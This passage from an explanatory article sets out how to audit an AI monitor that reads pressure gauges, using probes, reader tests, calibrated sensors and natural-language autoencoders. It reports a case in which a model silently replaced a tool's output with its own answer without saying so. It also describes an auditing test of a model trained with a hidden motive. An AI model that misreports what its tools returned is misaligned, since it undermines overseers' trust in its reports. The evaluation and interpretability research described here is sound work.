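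Even an accurate probe doesn't show that the model uses what the probe finds. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) notes that probes detect correlations rather than causal variables. The probe computes *w·h* from the representation *h*, but the rest of the model may depend on some other combination, *u·h*. If *w* and *u* are at right angles, *h* can change along *w* without affecting the answer. In Cacioli's experiment with Llama, for example, the direction that separated one-digit from two-digit numbers had little effect in the layers where the separation was clearest.

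So the evaluator has to intervene, for example by adding a multiple of *w* to *h* and seeing whether the reported pressure changes. The evaluator can also swap in the representation from a second photograph, as in the ostrich experiment, which avoids creating a state that no real picture would produce. If the answer doesn't change, the model may still use the information at another layer or token.

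A failed probe is weak evidence that the model didn't encode a detail. Kawasaki and colleagues got scores close to chance when they probed the visual tokens, but they had averaged all the tokens first, which can obscure a small detail.

### Recovering the measurement from the words

An evaluator can test how much a report conveys by giving it to a person or an unrelated model that hasn't seen the picture, asking for the pressure, and comparing the answer with the true value. It also helps to ask some readers to guess without the report, because someone who knows the plant may guess 5.5 bar anyway.

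For the words "low", "normal" and "high", the result follows from arithmetic. Suppose the needle is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10 bar, with boundaries at 4 and 7. The reader's best guesses are the midpoints 2, 5.5 and 8.5. A common score for such guesses is the fraction of variance explained,

$$1-\frac{\text{average of }(x-\hat{x})^2}{\text{variance of }x}=1-\frac{0.98}{8.33}\approx 0.88$$

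where *x* is the true pressure and $\hat{x}$ the reader's guess. Three words therefore explain 88% of the variance, although a reader who gets "normal" can't tell 4.2 bar from 6.8. A high overall score is compatible with losing exactly the difference an engineer needs. The evaluator should also score the reader on the decision itself, for example by giving two reports and asking whether the pressure rose between them.

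The reader test does not distinguish vague reports from false ones. "Normal" and a wrong "5.5 bar" both lead the reader to guess 5.5 when the needle is at 6.8, so someone still has to check the wording to see whether the report was vague or false.

### Comparing with a calibrated instrument

The most direct check is to put a calibrated sensor next to the gauge and compare its record with the AI system's. The average error can hide a serious problem, as it did for the models that found no collapsed lungs. If a monitor makes 900 readings by day with an average error of 0.1 bar and 100 at night with an average error of 0.6 bar, the overall average is only 0.15 bar, which hides the much larger error at night. It helps to compare errors by part of the scale, lighting, camera angle and closeness to an alarm limit. The direction of the errors also matters, because a steady error of +0.3 bar is easy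 to correct once it is known.

If the model states its uncertainty, the evaluator can check that as well. Its 90% confidence intervals should contain the sensor's value about 90% of the time. A model could achieve this by always giving very wide intervals, so the evaluator should also report their width.

A small test can miss rare errors. If a monitor raises the alarm in all 50 test cases, its true miss rate could still be about 6% (as a rule of thumb, the upper 95% confidence limit is 3 divided by the number of cases when there are no misses). A comparison with a sensor also covers only the conditions that occurred during the test, and it doesn't explain the errors it finds.

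### Translating internal activity into text

Probes detect only what an evaluator thinks to test for. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used a more open-ended method on Anthropic's Claude models. They trained one copy of a model to describe a representation in words and another to rebuild the representation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow a close reconstruction, much as in the reader test. The trained pairs explained 60 to 80% of the variance in the representations.

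Two models that train together might develop a private code. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so the ordinary meaning of the text seems to carry most of the information.

In one of their cases, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to do a sum with a code tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491, the correct answer, and didn't mention that the tool had returned a different number. The translations suggested that it had computed 491 beforehand and used that instead of the tool's output, and a separate method of tracing influences inside the model supported this. An AI monitor would make the same kind of error if it reported an expected pressure instead of the reading on the dial.

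The translations also contain invented details. One translation of a text about Korean historical records mentioned a chronicle that wasn't in the text. Claims about general themes were right more often than specific ones, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were right more often than those that appeared once. This is a problem for checking a gauge reading, because an exact value such as "6.8 bar" is a specific detail, while "a gauge in its normal range" is a general theme.

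Even so, the method can find things that other tools miss. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test in which researchers trained a hidden motive into a model and an automated auditor tried to find it. The auditor succeeded in 12 to 15% of attempts with the translations and in under 3% without them. The translations are therefore a useful source of leads, but an evaluator would have to confirm each one in another way.

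Anthropic also uses independent methods to try to confirm what the translations suggest before fully trusting it. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading what a model writes may reveal less of its misbehaviour. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitoring tools that inspect a model's representations directly. The team's monitoring work looks for misaligned behaviour, so it provides little evidence about whether models misread physical measurements.

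Some tools that turn a model's internal activity into words have the same vocabulary limit as the reports they would be used to check. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe one such tool, the J++ lens. Like the logit lens, it reads out the concepts at a layer as tokens, and it also filters out tokens that seem spurious. Because its output is limited to tokens, it has no single term for something like the outline of a particular crack.

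Free text is less restricted, because it can include numbers and comparisons such as "just below the 7". But training does little to reward the describing model for including them. If moving the needle by half a bar accounts for a thousandth of the variance in a representation, training barely penalizes leaving it out, and the descriptions already miss 20 to 40% of the variance. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also suggest that models may encode some information in a form that can't be put into words, though the researchers don't know how much this matters.

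An evaluator could test for the limit by training a probe to read the pressure from the original representations, then applying it to the ones rebuilt from text. If the probe separated 6.3 from 6.8 bar in the originals but not in the rebuilt ones, the difference was lost either in translating the representations into text or in rebuilding them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their models on text, so the method would first have to work on pictures of gauges.

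The amount of computation required is another obstacle. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so translating all 256 patches of one small picture would take about 128,000. Anthropic considers the method impractical for large-scale monitoring while a model is training. A system that checks a gauge every hour could feasibly translate one or two representations per picture, if someone knew which ones to choose.

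### An audit of one monitor

A hypothetical boiler-room monitor illustrates how an audit could work. Every hour, a VLM receives a photograph of the pressure gauge and writes a line in the log. The normal range ends at 7 bar, and the engineers also want to know if the pressure rises by 0.5 bar from one day to the next.

1. **Work out the precision the engineers need.** If each reading has an independent random error with standard deviation *s*, the difference between two readings has an error of *s*√2. For a rise of 0.5 bar to be twice that, *s* can be at most 0.18 bar.
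2. **Check the picture after resizing.** If a change of 0.2 bar moves the tip of the needle by only a pixel or two, the camera should go closer before anyone blames the model.
3. **Compare the log with a calibrated sensor for a month.** This gives about 720 pairs of readings. The pressure may stay between 5 and 6 bar the whole time, so the evaluator should also photograph a spare gauge on a test bench at every fifth of a bar from 4 to 9.
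4. **Run the boundary sweep on the bench photographs.** Half of the trials should use a different limit for "normal".
5. **Hide the needle in 50 photographs.** Any pressure that the monitor reports for these is a failure, even if it happens to be right.
6. **Give 100 pairs of log entries to an engineer who hasn't seen the photographs.** The engineer says whether the pressure rose, fell or stayed the same, and the sensor's record shows how often that was right.

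Probes come last, and are useful only if the monitor fails the earlier tests and its developer can inspect the model. They can help the developer decide whether to retrain the encoder or the language model, but the engineers don't need them to decide whether to trust the log. After any change of model, prompt or camera, the engineers should repeat at least a shorter version of the audit, because the old results may no longer apply.

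The monitor can describe the pressure with a word when every pressure that word covers leads to the same action, as on a display for visitors. If the results show that its errors are small enough, it should give the engineers a number with its uncertainty and the change since the day before, such as "6.4 bar, give or take 0.3, up 0.5 since yesterday".

If the model's numbers are too inaccurate but a person can read the dial in the photograph, the monitoring software should attach an enlarged crop of the dial. A crop is also the best way to report something with no name and no obvious measurement, like the shape of a stain under a valve. The software should take the crop from the original photograph, since the resized version may have lost the detail.

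The monitor should refer the case to a person when steam hides the needle or when the alarm limit falls within the reading's margin of error. With a margin of 0.3 bar, this covers readings from 6.7 to 7.3 bar. If the boiler normally runs at 6.8 bar, someone will have to go to the boiler room 24 times a day, so the plant would do better to keep the calibrated sensor.
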